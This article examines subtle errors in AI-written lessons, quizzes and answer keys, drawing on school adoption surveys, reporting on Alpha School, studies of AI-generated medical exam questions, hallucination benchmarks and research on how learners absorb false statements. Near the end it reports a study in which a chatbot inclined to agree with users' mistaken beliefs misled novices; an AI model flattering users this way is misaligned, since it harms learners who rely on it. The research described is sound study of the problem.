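# Checking AI-Written Teaching and Training Material for Errors That Are Hard to Spot

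## Machine-written teaching material and the errors that escape notice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a lesson, a worked solution, feedback on an essay, or a quiz with its answer key in well under a minute. Teachers, publishers, universities and employers use them to do so. Most of the text is fluent and much of it is right, but some of it is wrong, and some of the mistakes are subtle errors, which look correct to anyone who does not already know the answer. Learners do not already know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice subtle errors in instructional material (anything written to teach or test, from a spelling worksheet to a training module for nurses).

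Textbooks have always contained errors. The new difficulty is that a model can write a physics problem far faster than a physicist can check it.

### What AI writes, and who checks it

The best adoption figures are for American schools. RAND, a research organisation, found that the share of surveyed teachers who used AI to plan instruction rose from roughly a quarter in the 2023–24 school year to more than half in 2024–25. The polling firm Gallup found that about six in ten teachers used some AI tool in 2024–25, and those who used one weekly reported saving nearly six hours a week. Both findings appear in *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a September brief from EdReports, an independent American reviewer of school curricula. The figures run only to mid-2025, and because they count teachers rather than materials, someone who asked for a single quiz counts as much as someone who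 generates every handout.

Neither survey covers universities or employers. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* describes a 2025 randomised experiment in introductory physics at Harvard that compared an AI tutor trained by the students' professors with active-learning classes. The tutored students' median learning gains were more than twice as high. Students would presumably also learn a wrong formula well from such a tutor.

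For its brief, EdReports looked at ten providers of school materials: four large publishers, three mid-sized ones and three digital-first companies. It sorted their AI features by who uses them. Some draft lesson plans and worksheets or score work for a teacher, who should make the final check before anything reaches the class. Others tutor students directly, or write practice problems and reading passages on demand, without an adult seeing the output first. All ten companies told customers in some form that AI supports teachers and does not replace them, which the trade calls keeping a "human in the loop". A few explain what that human does, but for the rest, EdReports could not tell whether the product has any built-in check.

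Outside evidence was even scarcer. Only one of the ten companies cited a third-party evaluation of how its AI tool affects student outcomes. Several cited research on older products to which they had since added AI, and that research often predates the addition. EdReports also found no standard way to compare the instructional quality of AI features. Common Sense Media, which had rated more than 2,800 educational products for learning potential, paused those ratings in January 2026 to focus on the risks AI products pose to children. Because the EdReports scan relied only on what companies publish, without any product testing, it cannot show how often the material is wrong, but it does show that much of the checking falls to individual districts and teachers.

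State education agencies have issued guidance on vetting and buying AI tools, according to Education Week (2026). Pennsylvania tells schools to keep a human in the loop when a tool is used for grading and discipline, but those uses don't include writing worksheets. *Texas Rejected an AI-Driven School’s Bid to Open a Charter* (Churchill, 2026) reported that private schools in Texas could join the state's voucher programme, which pays towards tuition, without meeting the state's curriculum standards. *What’s Out There?* (2026), a scan of classroom tools by the American Institutes for Research, concluded that educators need guidance to evaluate whether AI outputs are accurate.

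Teachers also pass material to one another. Bellwether (2026), an education policy organisation, described AI-made worksheets on Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for lesson plans, that were full of typos and other errors. It noted that the cost of producing another bad worksheet is approaching zero. Quality control on the site was not strong even before chatbots. The seller may not have read such a worksheet carefully, but a teacher who downloads it may reasonably assume that they did.

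### An obvious error and a subtle one

In August 2026, a pupil at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, came home from his first day and asked his mother about a map in the school's annual student agenda that labelled their state "Venecky". The local television station WDRB (2026) reported that the map also had "Lookoong" for Louisiana and "Alotome" for Alabama. His mother, Stacey Morris, found a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon in the agenda. Administrators warned teachers of a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 to 36 and told them to have students tear those pages out.

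The errors look like the work of an image generator, but neither the school nor the district confirmed it. According to WDRB's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*, the school designed the booklet and the district printed it, at a cost of more than $3,000. The district called the case isolated and stressed that it did not involve a curriculum resource.

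The boy caught the mistake because he knew the name of his own state. A child who had never seen a periodic table would have had more trouble spotting mistakes in one. Even obvious errors survive if nobody checks. The adults who designed, printed and distributed the booklet could presumably spell Kentucky, but they let eighteen bad pages through.

A subtle error survives even when people do look. Consider this worked solution, invented for illustration:

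> **Solve 12/x > 4.**
> Multiply both sides by x: 12 > 4x.
> Divide both sides by 4: 3 > x.
> **Answer:** x < 3.
> **Check:** if x = 2, then 12/2 = 6, and 6 > 4.

The multiplication is invalid because the problem allows x to be negative, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction. If x = −1, the left side is −12, which is not greater than 4. The correct answer is 0 < x < 3.

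The mistake is hard to spot because the spelling and arithmetic are correct and each line resembles a step the learner has taken many times with ordinary equations. The check is also correct. A student who tries x = 1 will find that it works, and one who tries x = 5 will find that it fails, and both results match the answer given. Only trying zero or a negative number reveals the mistake, and a student who thinks of doing that probably knows the rule already. If the same answer goes into the key of an online quiz, the software will mark down a student who gives the correct answer, 0 < x < 3.

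### The case of Alpha School

Alpha School, a fast-growing American private-school network, depends more heavily than most on machine-written lessons. Its students spend about two hours a day on core subjects with an AI tutor and the afternoons in workshops. Fortune (2026) put its enrolment at more than 1,200 and reported that its adult "guides" get to know and motivate the students but do not plan lessons or grade homework. Any checking of the lessons therefore has to happen mostly before they reach students. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*, counted 2,600 public school students who also use the company's software.

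Earlier in 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, an investigation of a school that uses AI to generate lesson plans. Drawing on internal documents and the accounts of former employees, it reported that some of these plans were faulty and, according to the school's own documentation, sometimes do "more harm than good". Walker (2026), in *AI School Praised by Education Secretary McMahon*, quotes an internal assessment that called the accuracy of the AI's content "a concern". According to WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), the 404 Media reporter also found illogical multiple-choice questions.

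Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, a short summary of the investigation, says that the school is also accused of using AI to test whether AI-made materials were appropriate. A program that reads every lesson may well catch mistakes that a tired employee misses. But the AI writer and checker may make correlated errors, meaning mistakes that occur together because they share a blind spot. A model that multiplies an inequality by x without accounting for the sign of x may approve the same step when it checks the lesson.

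A spokesperson for Alpha told WBUR that the school "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its platform, privacy practices and approach to AI tools. The statement did not specify which claims were wrong or include any figures on accuracy. Another spokesperson told Scientific American that the company's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly".

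Documents in which a company criticises its own product deserve some weight, since staff have little reason to invent faults in it. But "sometimes" could mean one lesson in ten or one in a thousand. Test scores don't show how often lessons are wrong either. Alpha points to strong results in reading and mathematics, while internal data that Arshad obtained show only 42% of its students reaching the company's own learning goal. Andrew McEachin, a researcher who helped develop the test Alpha uses, told Scientific American that its scores cannot be traced to a specific programme or policy. They are even less useful for detecting a few wrong lessons in a programme that mostly works.

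Public scandals are also a poor guide to how many subtle errors are in circulation, because obvious errors are more likely to come to light. *The Broken Record*, a Second Breakfast blog post hostile to the whole enterprise, describes the school's readings and exercises as littered with garbled nonsense. Employees notice garbled text and reporters can quote it, but an inequality solved with one bad step would be unlikely to make the news.

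### From generation to correction

An error in instructional material can pass through up to six stages: generation, review, release, belief, practice and correction. First, a model generates an item, the smallest unit that someone can review on its own, such as one question, one hint or one paragraph of explanation. A teacher, a program or a subject expert (someone qualified to judge whether the content is true and fits current practice) may then review the item, or nobody may. After the item is released to learners, a learner may believe the error and then put it into practice, for example in an exam or at a patient's bedside. Correction can come at any point after release, and it has to fix the item and reach the people who learned from it.

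Farnsley's map had already been released when a child laughed at it, and correcting it meant tearing out pages. The error in the inequality would spread further, because some students would have used the method in other problems by the time anyone spotted it. Withdrawing the page would not stop them from using it out of habit.

### Counting errors

Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 quiz questions and 40 of them are wrong. The error rate, the share of items that contain an error, is 4%. A reviewer then reads all 1,000 and sorts them as follows.

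| | Marked as wrong | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct items | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| All items | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The reviewer caught 30 of the 40 wrong items, a detection rate of 75%. The reviewer also marked 48 correct items as wrong, and these false alarms are 5% of all correct items. If the publisher fixes the 30 real errors without introducing new ones, 10 wrong items remain and the error rate falls to 1%.

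The reviewer wrongly flags only one correct item in twenty, but 48 of its 78 flags are false alarms because correct items far outnumber wrong ones. Someone has to check all 78, and a person who keeps finding false alarms may start to dismiss flags without checking them.

The publisher doesn't know about the 10 missed errors either. It sees 78 flags and, after investigation, 30 confirmed mistakes, so it could easily conclude that the original error rate was 3%. Overall accuracy doesn't help much in judging the reviewer, because someone who passed every question unread would be correct on 96% of them with a detection rate of zero.

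An error rate means little without a definition of both "error" and "item", and measured rates for real AI material vary with those definitions. If 4% of a publisher's questions are wrong, and it groups them into lessons of 20 and counts any lesson with a wrong question as wrong, the error rate for the same material becomes about 56%, assuming that the errors are independent (1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56).

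### Shared and personalised material

The same error rate can cause very different problems depending on how many people read each item. Suppose 10,000 learners each study 200 items, with an error rate of 1%.

If 10,000 learners follow one shared course of 200 items and 2 of the items are wrong, every learner sees both errors, for a total of 20,000 encounters. An expert spending two minutes on each item could read the whole course in under seven hours, which is little time for checking material that every learner will use.

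Personalised material, which a model generates for one learner and few or no other people see, leads to the same 20,000 encounters if the model writes 2 million items, 20,000 of them are wrong, and each wrong item has one reader. Reading every item at two minutes each would take one person about 67,000 hours, or some 33 years of full-time work. Reviewers often cannot check an item before release anyway, because it does not exist until the learner asks for it. Learners cannot compare notes on it either, because their classmates have usually not seen it.

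This contrast is a little overstated, because personalised items come from the same model and often from the same instructions, so the 20,000 errors would probably include many variants of a few mistakes. That makes them worse in one respect, since a single weakness in the model can mislead thousands of learners through differently worded explanations. It also helps checkers, because finding one variant may help them find the others.

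Carl Hendrick, a senior learning scientist at Alpha, argues in favour of teaching software that a company can update it across all its classrooms at once, whereas good teaching does not scale. This is a real advantage over a printed textbook when learners share the same lesson. When lessons are personalised, an update changes only what the model writes next. The company still has to tell the learners who read an earlier, faulty explanation, and it cannot identify them unless it kept a copy of what the model wrote.

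## What kinds of errors occur, and how often

The worked solution to 12/x > 4 failed because of an invalid step. Instructional material can also contain a false fact, a wrong answer key, a question with two defensible answers, guidance that is out of date or wrong for the learner's country, or a rule with a condition missing. A model can also change the meaning of a correct text when it simplifies or personalises it. Any of these errors can be subtle, but they need different checks. Redoing a calculation will catch some wrong answer keys, but it won't catch outdated guidance.

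### Seven kinds of error

The simplest error is a false fact. For *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026) had specialists at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire review AI-written questions for trainee doctors and record what was wrong with them. One comment was "choice C: erm41 is not a mutation". Erm41 is a gene that some relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium carry, and it can protect them from certain antibiotics. Bacteria also become resistant through mutations, so a trainee who half remembers the topic has little reason to doubt the answer choice.

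A question can contain no false statements and still have the wrong answer marked as correct. For example, a quiz might ask which of Mercury, Earth, Mars and Jupiter has the shortest day, and list Mercury as the answer. Mercury has the shortest year, but Jupiter has the shortest day, at about ten hours. One Dartmouth reviewer disagreed with a marked answer and edited the question so that a different choice was best. In another question, none of the options was correct.

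An invalid step can still produce a correct answer. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, so a check that compares only final answers will miss the error. The same trick turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) cites an engineering example from earlier research, in which GPT-4 sometimes added nonexistent forces to its diagrams when solving problems about structures at rest.

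Some questions have two defensible answers, and experts may disagree about which is correct. In *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) describe a review board that prepared questions for the Swiss specialist examination in gynaecology and obstetrics. Its members sometimes disagreed because their hospitals treat the same condition differently. A trainee could therefore lose the mark for giving the answer her own hospital taught her.

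Guidance can go out of date between a model's training and a learner's lesson. A Dartmouth reviewer discarded one question because newer consensus guidelines had moved away from its answer. Guidance can also be current but wrong for the learner's location. America's model Food Code allows kitchens to hold hot food at 57°C, but the rule in England is generally 63°C, so a training module with the American figure would be wrong there. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* (Reid, French and colleagues, 2025) notes that generic question banks, which long predate chatbots, also miss regional differences.

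Experts can easily overlook an omitted condition because they may fill it in without noticing. One Dartmouth comment was "the answer presumes a diagnosis that the stem never states" (the stem is the part of a question before the options). A learner who doesn't know that the diagnosis matters may apply the answer to patients who don't have it.

The last kind of error appears when an AI adapts a correct text. Google's Learn Your Way, an experimental system, rewrites textbook chapters to suit a learner's school grade and interests. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (Martín, Globerson and colleagues, 2025) includes part of an economics chapter that the system adapted for a soccer fan. The excerpt uses the transfer market, where clubs buy and sell players, to explain markets, and it equates a player's income with the player's value to clubs. But the buying club pays the transfer fee to the selling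 club, and the player negotiates a separate wage. Many soccer fans would notice this small error, but a pupil who selected soccer as an interest without following transfer news might not.

These kinds of error overlap. An omitted condition often creates a second defensible answer, and an outdated guideline is a factual error that was once correct. Any count of errors by kind therefore depends partly on which label a reviewer chooses.

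### Pathology and anatomy questions

The Dartmouth study began as an ordinary teaching exercise in the 2024–25 academic year, when staff used GPT-4, an already ageing OpenAI model, to write multiple-choice questions for weekly sessions with trainee pathologists. They used a standard prompt to request ten questions at a time, each with a short clinical case, four options, one correct answer and a brief justification. When staff supplied source documents, the prompt included an instruction to stick to them. Of the 19 reviewers, 13 were fully qualified specialists and the rest were fellows or senior residents. Usually only one reviewer read each question, often the person about to teach with it.

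Of 260 questions, the reviewers kept 108 (41.5%) unchanged, edited 86 (33.1%) and discarded 66 (25.4%).

Reviewers discarded 66 of the 260 questions, but technical accuracy accounted for only 21.2% of the discards. That is about 14 questions, or about 5% of the 260, and in half of them the options did not include a correct answer. Reviewers discarded another 28 for being too easy, too hard or too obscure, and 21 mostly because they tested the wrong thing. The remaining three had no stated reason.

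That 5% is a minimum. Some of the 86 edited questions also contained real errors, but Ould Ismail and colleagues do not say how many edits corrected a fact rather than just improving the wording. The 14 also exclude any wrong questions that reviewers discarded mainly for another fault, such as being too easy. A single reviewer will also have missed some errors.

Reviewers also rated each question's clarity and accuracy from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how strongly each rating predicted the decision to discard, edit or keep the question, with the other rating held constant. An extra point for clarity raised the odds of a more favourable decision by 68% (95% confidence interval 12% to 154%). An extra point for accuracy raised them by 31% (95% confidence interval −2% to 75%), which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066).

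The two intervals overlap heavily, so the data cannot establish whether clarity or accuracy mattered more to the reviewers. Most discards had nothing to do with accuracy, and even the discarded questions averaged 4.2 out of 5 for it. Ould Ismail and colleagues suggest that measurable qualities such as clarity could help to decide which questions need attention. That might work for badly written questions, but it would be a poor way to find subtle errors, because the questions that contain them tend to be clearly written.

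The results also varied by field. Reviewers kept 60% of the molecular pathology questions unchanged but discarded 42% of those on clinical microbiology. This may be because molecular pathology relies on codified rules for interpreting genetic variants, while microbiology involves complicated laboratory workflows and patterns of drug resistance that vary by region and over time. But different people reviewed the two fields, so the microbiologists may just have been stricter.

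In *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration* (2025), McLin, Croniger and Wilson-Delfosse report a similar test in anatomy. They built a chatbot on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and had it write 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each drawing on at least two open-access references. Three experts, in anatomy, radiology and ultrasound, judged 83 of the questions factually correct and potentially usable, but only 33 of those needed no revision and fitted the course. The other 17 were unusable, mostly because of factual errors. A few gave away the answer or were too ambiguous to answer.

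McLin and colleagues give no exact number for the factual errors. If "primarily" means more than half, the 100 questions contained 9 to 16 of them, despite the references. They were probably not spread evenly. Of the 17 unusable questions, 7 were among the 20 on the female genitourinary system and 6 were among the 20 on the neck and thyroid. All 20 questions on the male genitourinary system were potentially usable, so a teacher who checked only that set would have found no unusable questions.

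### Questions that people wrote

Human authors also make many mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite research that found significant flaws in up to 85% of questions written by experienced educators, and another study that found flaws in 70% of the questions in a Spanish entrance exam for medical residents. Those flaws include wording that gives away the answer and wrong options that nobody would choose, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often human authors get a fact wrong.

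The Swiss exam offers a closer comparison. It reused 94 expert-written questions from its question bank, all of which had already passed expert review, statistical analysis after an earlier exam and a check of candidates' comments. After the new exam, the organisers still had to drop five of them (about 5%) for factual or formal reasons.

For the same exam, Anschuetz and colleagues needed 90 drafts from GPT-4o to get 45 that were fit to send to the review board. Most exclusions were for low difficulty or structural flaws, while 12 drafts had inaccurate, clinically irrelevant or unclear content. The board did not know which questions came from AI. It approved 23 of the 45 AI questions and 15 of 23 new questions written by human experts.

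The 5% and the 12 in 90 can't be compared fairly, because the bank questions had been filtered for years and the AI drafts hadn't been filtered at all. The Swiss figures do suggest that zero errors is an unrealistic standard for either kind of author.

### Random and systematic errors

A model may give different answers when it is asked the same question several times. An error is random if it appears in only some of the answers and systematic if it appears in nearly all of them.

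Deutsch and Oca, who needed wrong solutions for a survey of engineering students, measured both kinds in GPT-5.1. They took 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, and gave the model a screenshot of each one 100 times. Every attempt was a fresh conversation, on a setting that lets answers vary, and the model could reply only with a letter from A to E. It was right in 76.25% of the 2,000 attempts. The wrong answers were very unevenly distributed:

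| Result over 100 attempts | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 11 | 0 |
| Correct 98 times | 3 | 6 |
| Sometimes correct | 3 | 169 |
| Never correct | 3 | 300 |
| Total | 20 | 475 |

Overall accuracy was 76%, but the model was almost never wrong on most of these questions and almost always wrong on three. Those three questions produced 63% of all the wrong answers. On two of them, the model chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts.

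GPT-5.1 did worse on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism, answering correctly in 57.12% of attempts. It always answered 11 of the questions correctly and never answered two correctly. On one of those two, it chose the same wrong option in 87 of the 100 attempts.

A teacher who doubts an answer may ask the model to generate it again and see whether it changes. This works fairly well for random errors. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, five attempts will all agree only 1 time in 16, so the teacher will probably see a conflict and investigate.

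The method fails for systematic errors. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p, then n attempts will all give it with probability pⁿ, and when p is 1, every attempt will give the same wrong answer. A hundred identical answers make a value of p below about 0.97 unlikely, but they don't prove that p is 1. Even at 0.97, five attempts would all give the wrong answer 86% of the time. In most of the remaining cases only one attempt would differ, so a teacher who went with the majority would still choose the wrong answer.

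Regenerating an answer uses the same model and input, so whatever caused the first error is still there. To expose the error, the teacher needs a check that doesn't share its cause, such as a trusted textbook, an independent calculation or a physicist. Agreement between attempts is still some evidence that an answer is correct. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer on every attempt for 13 of the mechanics questions, and 11 of those answers were right. But a teacher who took agreement as proof would have accepted the two wrong answers, with more confidence than before she checked.

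The screenshots make the result harder to interpret, because the model may have understood the physics but misread a diagram. Typing out the question might then have fixed the error. Answering someone else's question is also a different task from writing a new one, although a model that writes a quiz has to answer its own questions to fill in the key. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well get these questions right but could still make systematic errors of their own on others.

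### What an average rating hides

Google evaluated Learn Your Way by asking experts to rate it rather than by counting errors. Martín and colleagues took ten chapters from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, on subjects from Roman economics to the immune system. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to adapt each chapter for three random combinations of grade level and interest. Experts in teaching then rated the resulting slides, quizzes, audio lessons and other components on a list of criteria, with three raters for each component. *Learn Your Way* (Elidan and Haramaty, 2025), Google's own summary, reported an average of 0.85 or higher on every criterion.

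Accuracy was one of the criteria. A rater gave 1 to a component that was accurate and faithful to the source, 0.5 to one that kept the main concepts intact but might have "minor inaccuracies" or gaps, and 0 to one that contradicted the source, contained major inaccuracies or left out major concepts.

Very different sets of material can average 0.85. In one set, 70% of the ratings could be 1 and 30% could be 0.5, so nearly a third would reflect a small fault and none a serious one. In another, 85% could be 1 and 15% could be 0. A school might accept the first set after light editing, but it should not release the second.

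Averaging across raters also loses information. If two raters give a component full marks and the third gives it zero because it reverses cause and effect, the component scores 0.67 out of 1. The average across this component and 29 flawless ones is 0.99. The third rater may be the only one who knows the subject well enough to spot the error, but averaging gives her score the same weight as the others.

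Each rating also covers a lot of material. A Learn Your Way quiz has five to ten questions, and raters could treat one wrong answer in the key as a minor inaccuracy, even though it teaches pupils the wrong answer. A list of every fault that any rater noticed would be far more useful for finding subtle errors than the average rating, even if half the entries were false alarms.

### Comparing the rates

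These studies all produced a number that someone could quote as "the error rate of AI teaching material", but the numbers describe different things.

| Study | Model | What it counted | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ould Ismail and colleagues | GPT-4 | New questions | Usually one reviewer | 25% discarded |
| McLin and colleagues | GPT-4o | New questions | Three experts | 17% unusable |
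| Anschuetz and colleagues | GPT-4o | New questions | Initial screening for an exam | 13% inaccurate, irrelevant or unclear |
| Deutsch and Oca | GPT-5.1 | Attempts at existing questions | Known correct answers | 24% wrong in mechanics, 43% in electricity and magnetism |
| Martín and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Slide decks, quizzes and other components | Three experts in teaching | Average above 0.90 for the whole experience |

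Whether the pathology or the anatomy questions look worse can depend on what counts as an error. Reviewers rejected 25% of the pathology questions and 17% of the anatomy questions. But factual and technical problems appeared in at least 9% of the anatomy questions, compared with about 5% of the pathology questions. The 5% is a minimum, so even that order could be wrong. Counting every pathology question that a reviewer changed or discarded gives 58% of the same 260 questions.

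The number and type of reviewers also affect the error rate. Three experts from different specialties will probably find more faults than one tired lecturer, so a higher rate can reflect better checking. Deutsch and Oca avoided that problem by using questions with known answers, but they chose a test that targets common misunderstandings of physics, so their 24% is not the chance that a new physics question from the same model will be wrong.

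### How often current models guess

All the models in the table are outdated by late 2026. Newer ones contain more factual knowledge, but they differ greatly in how they respond when they lack an answer. This matters for teaching material because a confident guess reads the same as a fact.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions in fields that include health, law, science and business. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by the total of its wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that always declines to answer when it doesn't know would score 0%, and one that always guesses would score close to 100%, regardless of how much either knows.

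By this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 59% and 55%. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put the previous Astra at 51%, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%. The newer Astra guesses somewhat more often than the one it replaced. Google was still limiting Carbon to selected users in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so not every teacher could choose the more cautious models.

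The model with the most correct answers does not necessarily make the fewest errors. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. If each model wrote an answer key for these questions and nobody checked it, Fable's would contain over four times as many errors as Carbon's, though Carbon's would have more blanks.

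None of these percentages is an error rate for lessons. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy for current models, so the benchmark is much harder than most school material. Definitions of hallucination rate also differ. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI later changed. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model.

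How many errors a model's guessing adds to a lesson depends on how much of the subject the model already knows. For example, a model might guess wrongly on 59% of the questions it cannot answer correctly. If it knows 95% of what a quiz on fractions requires, it will give wrong answers to about 3% of the questions. If it knows only 40% of what a module on rare drug interactions requires, it will give wrong answers to about 35%.

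## How a wrong statement becomes a learner's belief

Suppose a student who is new to statistics reads this sentence in an AI-written lesson: "If a drug trial gives a p-value of 0.03, there is a 3% chance that the drug does not work." The sentence is short and clear, but it is wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the trial's if the drug had no effect. The probability that the drug has no effect is different, because it also depends on how plausible it was before the trial that the drug would work.

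The sentence can become her belief in four steps. First, she reads it without having seen another definition, so she doesn't object as a statistician would. Second, she takes the fact that it is easy to read and understand as a sign that it is true. Third, she rehearses it by copying it into her notes and answering a quiz question whose listed answer is 3%. Fourth, she builds later ideas on it.

A later lesson might ask how often a "successful" drug is useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and count any p-value below 0.05 as a success. If the trials detect 80% of the drugs that work, they produce 80 real successes. About 5% of the 900 useless drugs, or 45, will also succeed by chance. Useless drugs therefore make up 45 of the 125 successes, or 36%. The student expects less than 5%, which follows logically from what the first lesson taught her.

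*Beyond Final Answers* (2025), a test of AI maths tutors, describes this as the worst case, in which learners form misconceptions that compromise their later learning. In the best case, they notice the mistake and rightly trust the tutor less. The experimental evidence is much stronger for the first three steps than for the fourth, because most experiments test people on isolated facts soon after they read them.

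### Repetition and fluency

People tend to rate a statement as more truthful if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. They usually explain it by fluency, meaning that a repeated statement is easier to process than a new one and people wrongly take that ease as a sign of truth.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who could have corrected them. Most researchers had assumed that knowledge would limit the effect. Students at Duke University read a set of statements and later rated the truth of both repeated and new ones on a six-point scale, and a knowledge check at the end established which facts each student knew. In an example from Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, reading that a sari is the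 short plaid skirt worn by Scots made students more inclined to believe it later, even if they could name the kilt when asked. The effect appeared again in a second experiment, in which 40 other students simply judged statements true or untrue.

A higher rating is not quite a belief, since a student who rates the sari statement a point higher may still be fairly sure that it is false, and nobody in the experiment had to act on the answer. But these students sometimes relied on fluency even though they knew enough to reject the statement. The student reading about p-values lacks that knowledge, so she has little except fluency to judge by.

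Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes later experiments in which Nadia Brashier and her colleagues offered a $1 bonus and, in the second experiment, kept reminding participants about it, but the effect persisted. In Brashier's earlier research, asking people to rate the truth of each statement countered the effect only if they already knew something about the subject. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) points out a related gap, since some of the experiments in which truth-checking worked used true statements that participants generally knew beforehand. A lesson mostly contains statements the learner doesn't know.

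Reading slowly does not stop learners from absorbing errors either. Psychologists have planted false facts in stories and then tested readers' general knowledge. Readers repeated more of the false facts when the stories were presented more slowly. They repeated fewer when they had to mark whether each sentence contained an error, which hardly anyone does while studying.

Errors are also easy to miss in the premise of a question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* tested such questions with high financial incentives. Even after the researchers excluded responses from people who didn't know the relevant name or term, participants accepted the false premise 52% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing at random. A practice problem that begins "Since p = 0.03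 means a 3% chance that the drug is useless" would put a learner in a similar position, with her attention on the calculation that follows.

### Quizzes and marks

Practice questions generally help people remember what they have studied, but multiple-choice questions also make them read several wrong answers for every right one. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple choice testing*, gave participants a multiple-choice test and then a general-knowledge test on which they had to supply the answers themselves. Participants did better on facts the first test had covered. However, the more wrong options they had read, the smaller this benefit, and the more often they gave one of those options as the answer. The instructions had warned them not to guess, so they presumably thought many of these answers were right.

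*Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests* added a second round of testing a week later. Both the benefit and the harm had shrunk by then but not disappeared. In *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) concluded that the benefits of testing outweigh the harm from the false facts that students pick up.

That conclusion may not hold when the answer key is wrong. *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008) reports that feedback normally reduces the harm from wrong options. But feedback based on a wrong key marks a wrong option as right, which gives a student who chose the correct answer a reason to abandon it.

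Learners can repeat a false statement even after it has been corrected. In *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, some participants who had taken a true/false test repeated its false statements on a final test, although they had since learned that the statements were false and seen the correct information. This was fairly rare, but across three experiments it happened more often when the true/false test came after the study material, as quizzes do in most courses, than when it came before.

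A wrong mark can do harm without adding any new false statement. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied an AI grader from an introductory computer science course. Students explained in plain English what a piece of Python code did. The grader marked each explanation right or wrong and showed model answers either way. The students then worked on slightly modified versions of the same problems. They learned less when the grader had marked a wrong answer as right. Many had skimmed or skipped the model answers once they were marked right, and some seemed unwilling to accept that an answer the grader had accepted was wrong.

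Stronger students noticed these false approvals less often than weaker ones, and their results fell further. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that the stronger students may have been more confident in their wrong answers. Knowledge can protect learners only from errors that conflict with it. When a student already holds the misunderstanding that the grader approved, her confidence makes her less likely to recheck her answer.

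Chatbots can also confirm a misunderstanding the learner already has. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two purpose-built chatbots that behaved alike, except that one was much more inclined to agree when a user expressed a mistaken belief. The agreeable chatbot misled novices on problem-solving tasks.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how people cope with an AI tutor's wrong explanations when they are trying to learn a subject and can look things up, which trivia experiments cannot show. They built a chatbot for a Coursera-like learning site and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the introductory statistics topics that participants were studying. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems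 and used the chatbot as they saw fit.

Participants were unusually well equipped to catch the errors. They could use an online textbook and search engines throughout, every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it. Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from Li's university, Stevens Institute of Technology. Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, while those who encountered none averaged 60% to 66%, so the errors reduced scores by at least half.

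Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That works well for experts, but beginners often lack the relevant knowledge or have it wrong. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li thinks the chatbot's eloquent and confident replies encouraged this assumption, and participants who trusted it less did report its errors more often. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students who had found out that AI answers were wrong likewise described those answers as "convincing", "specific" and "logical".

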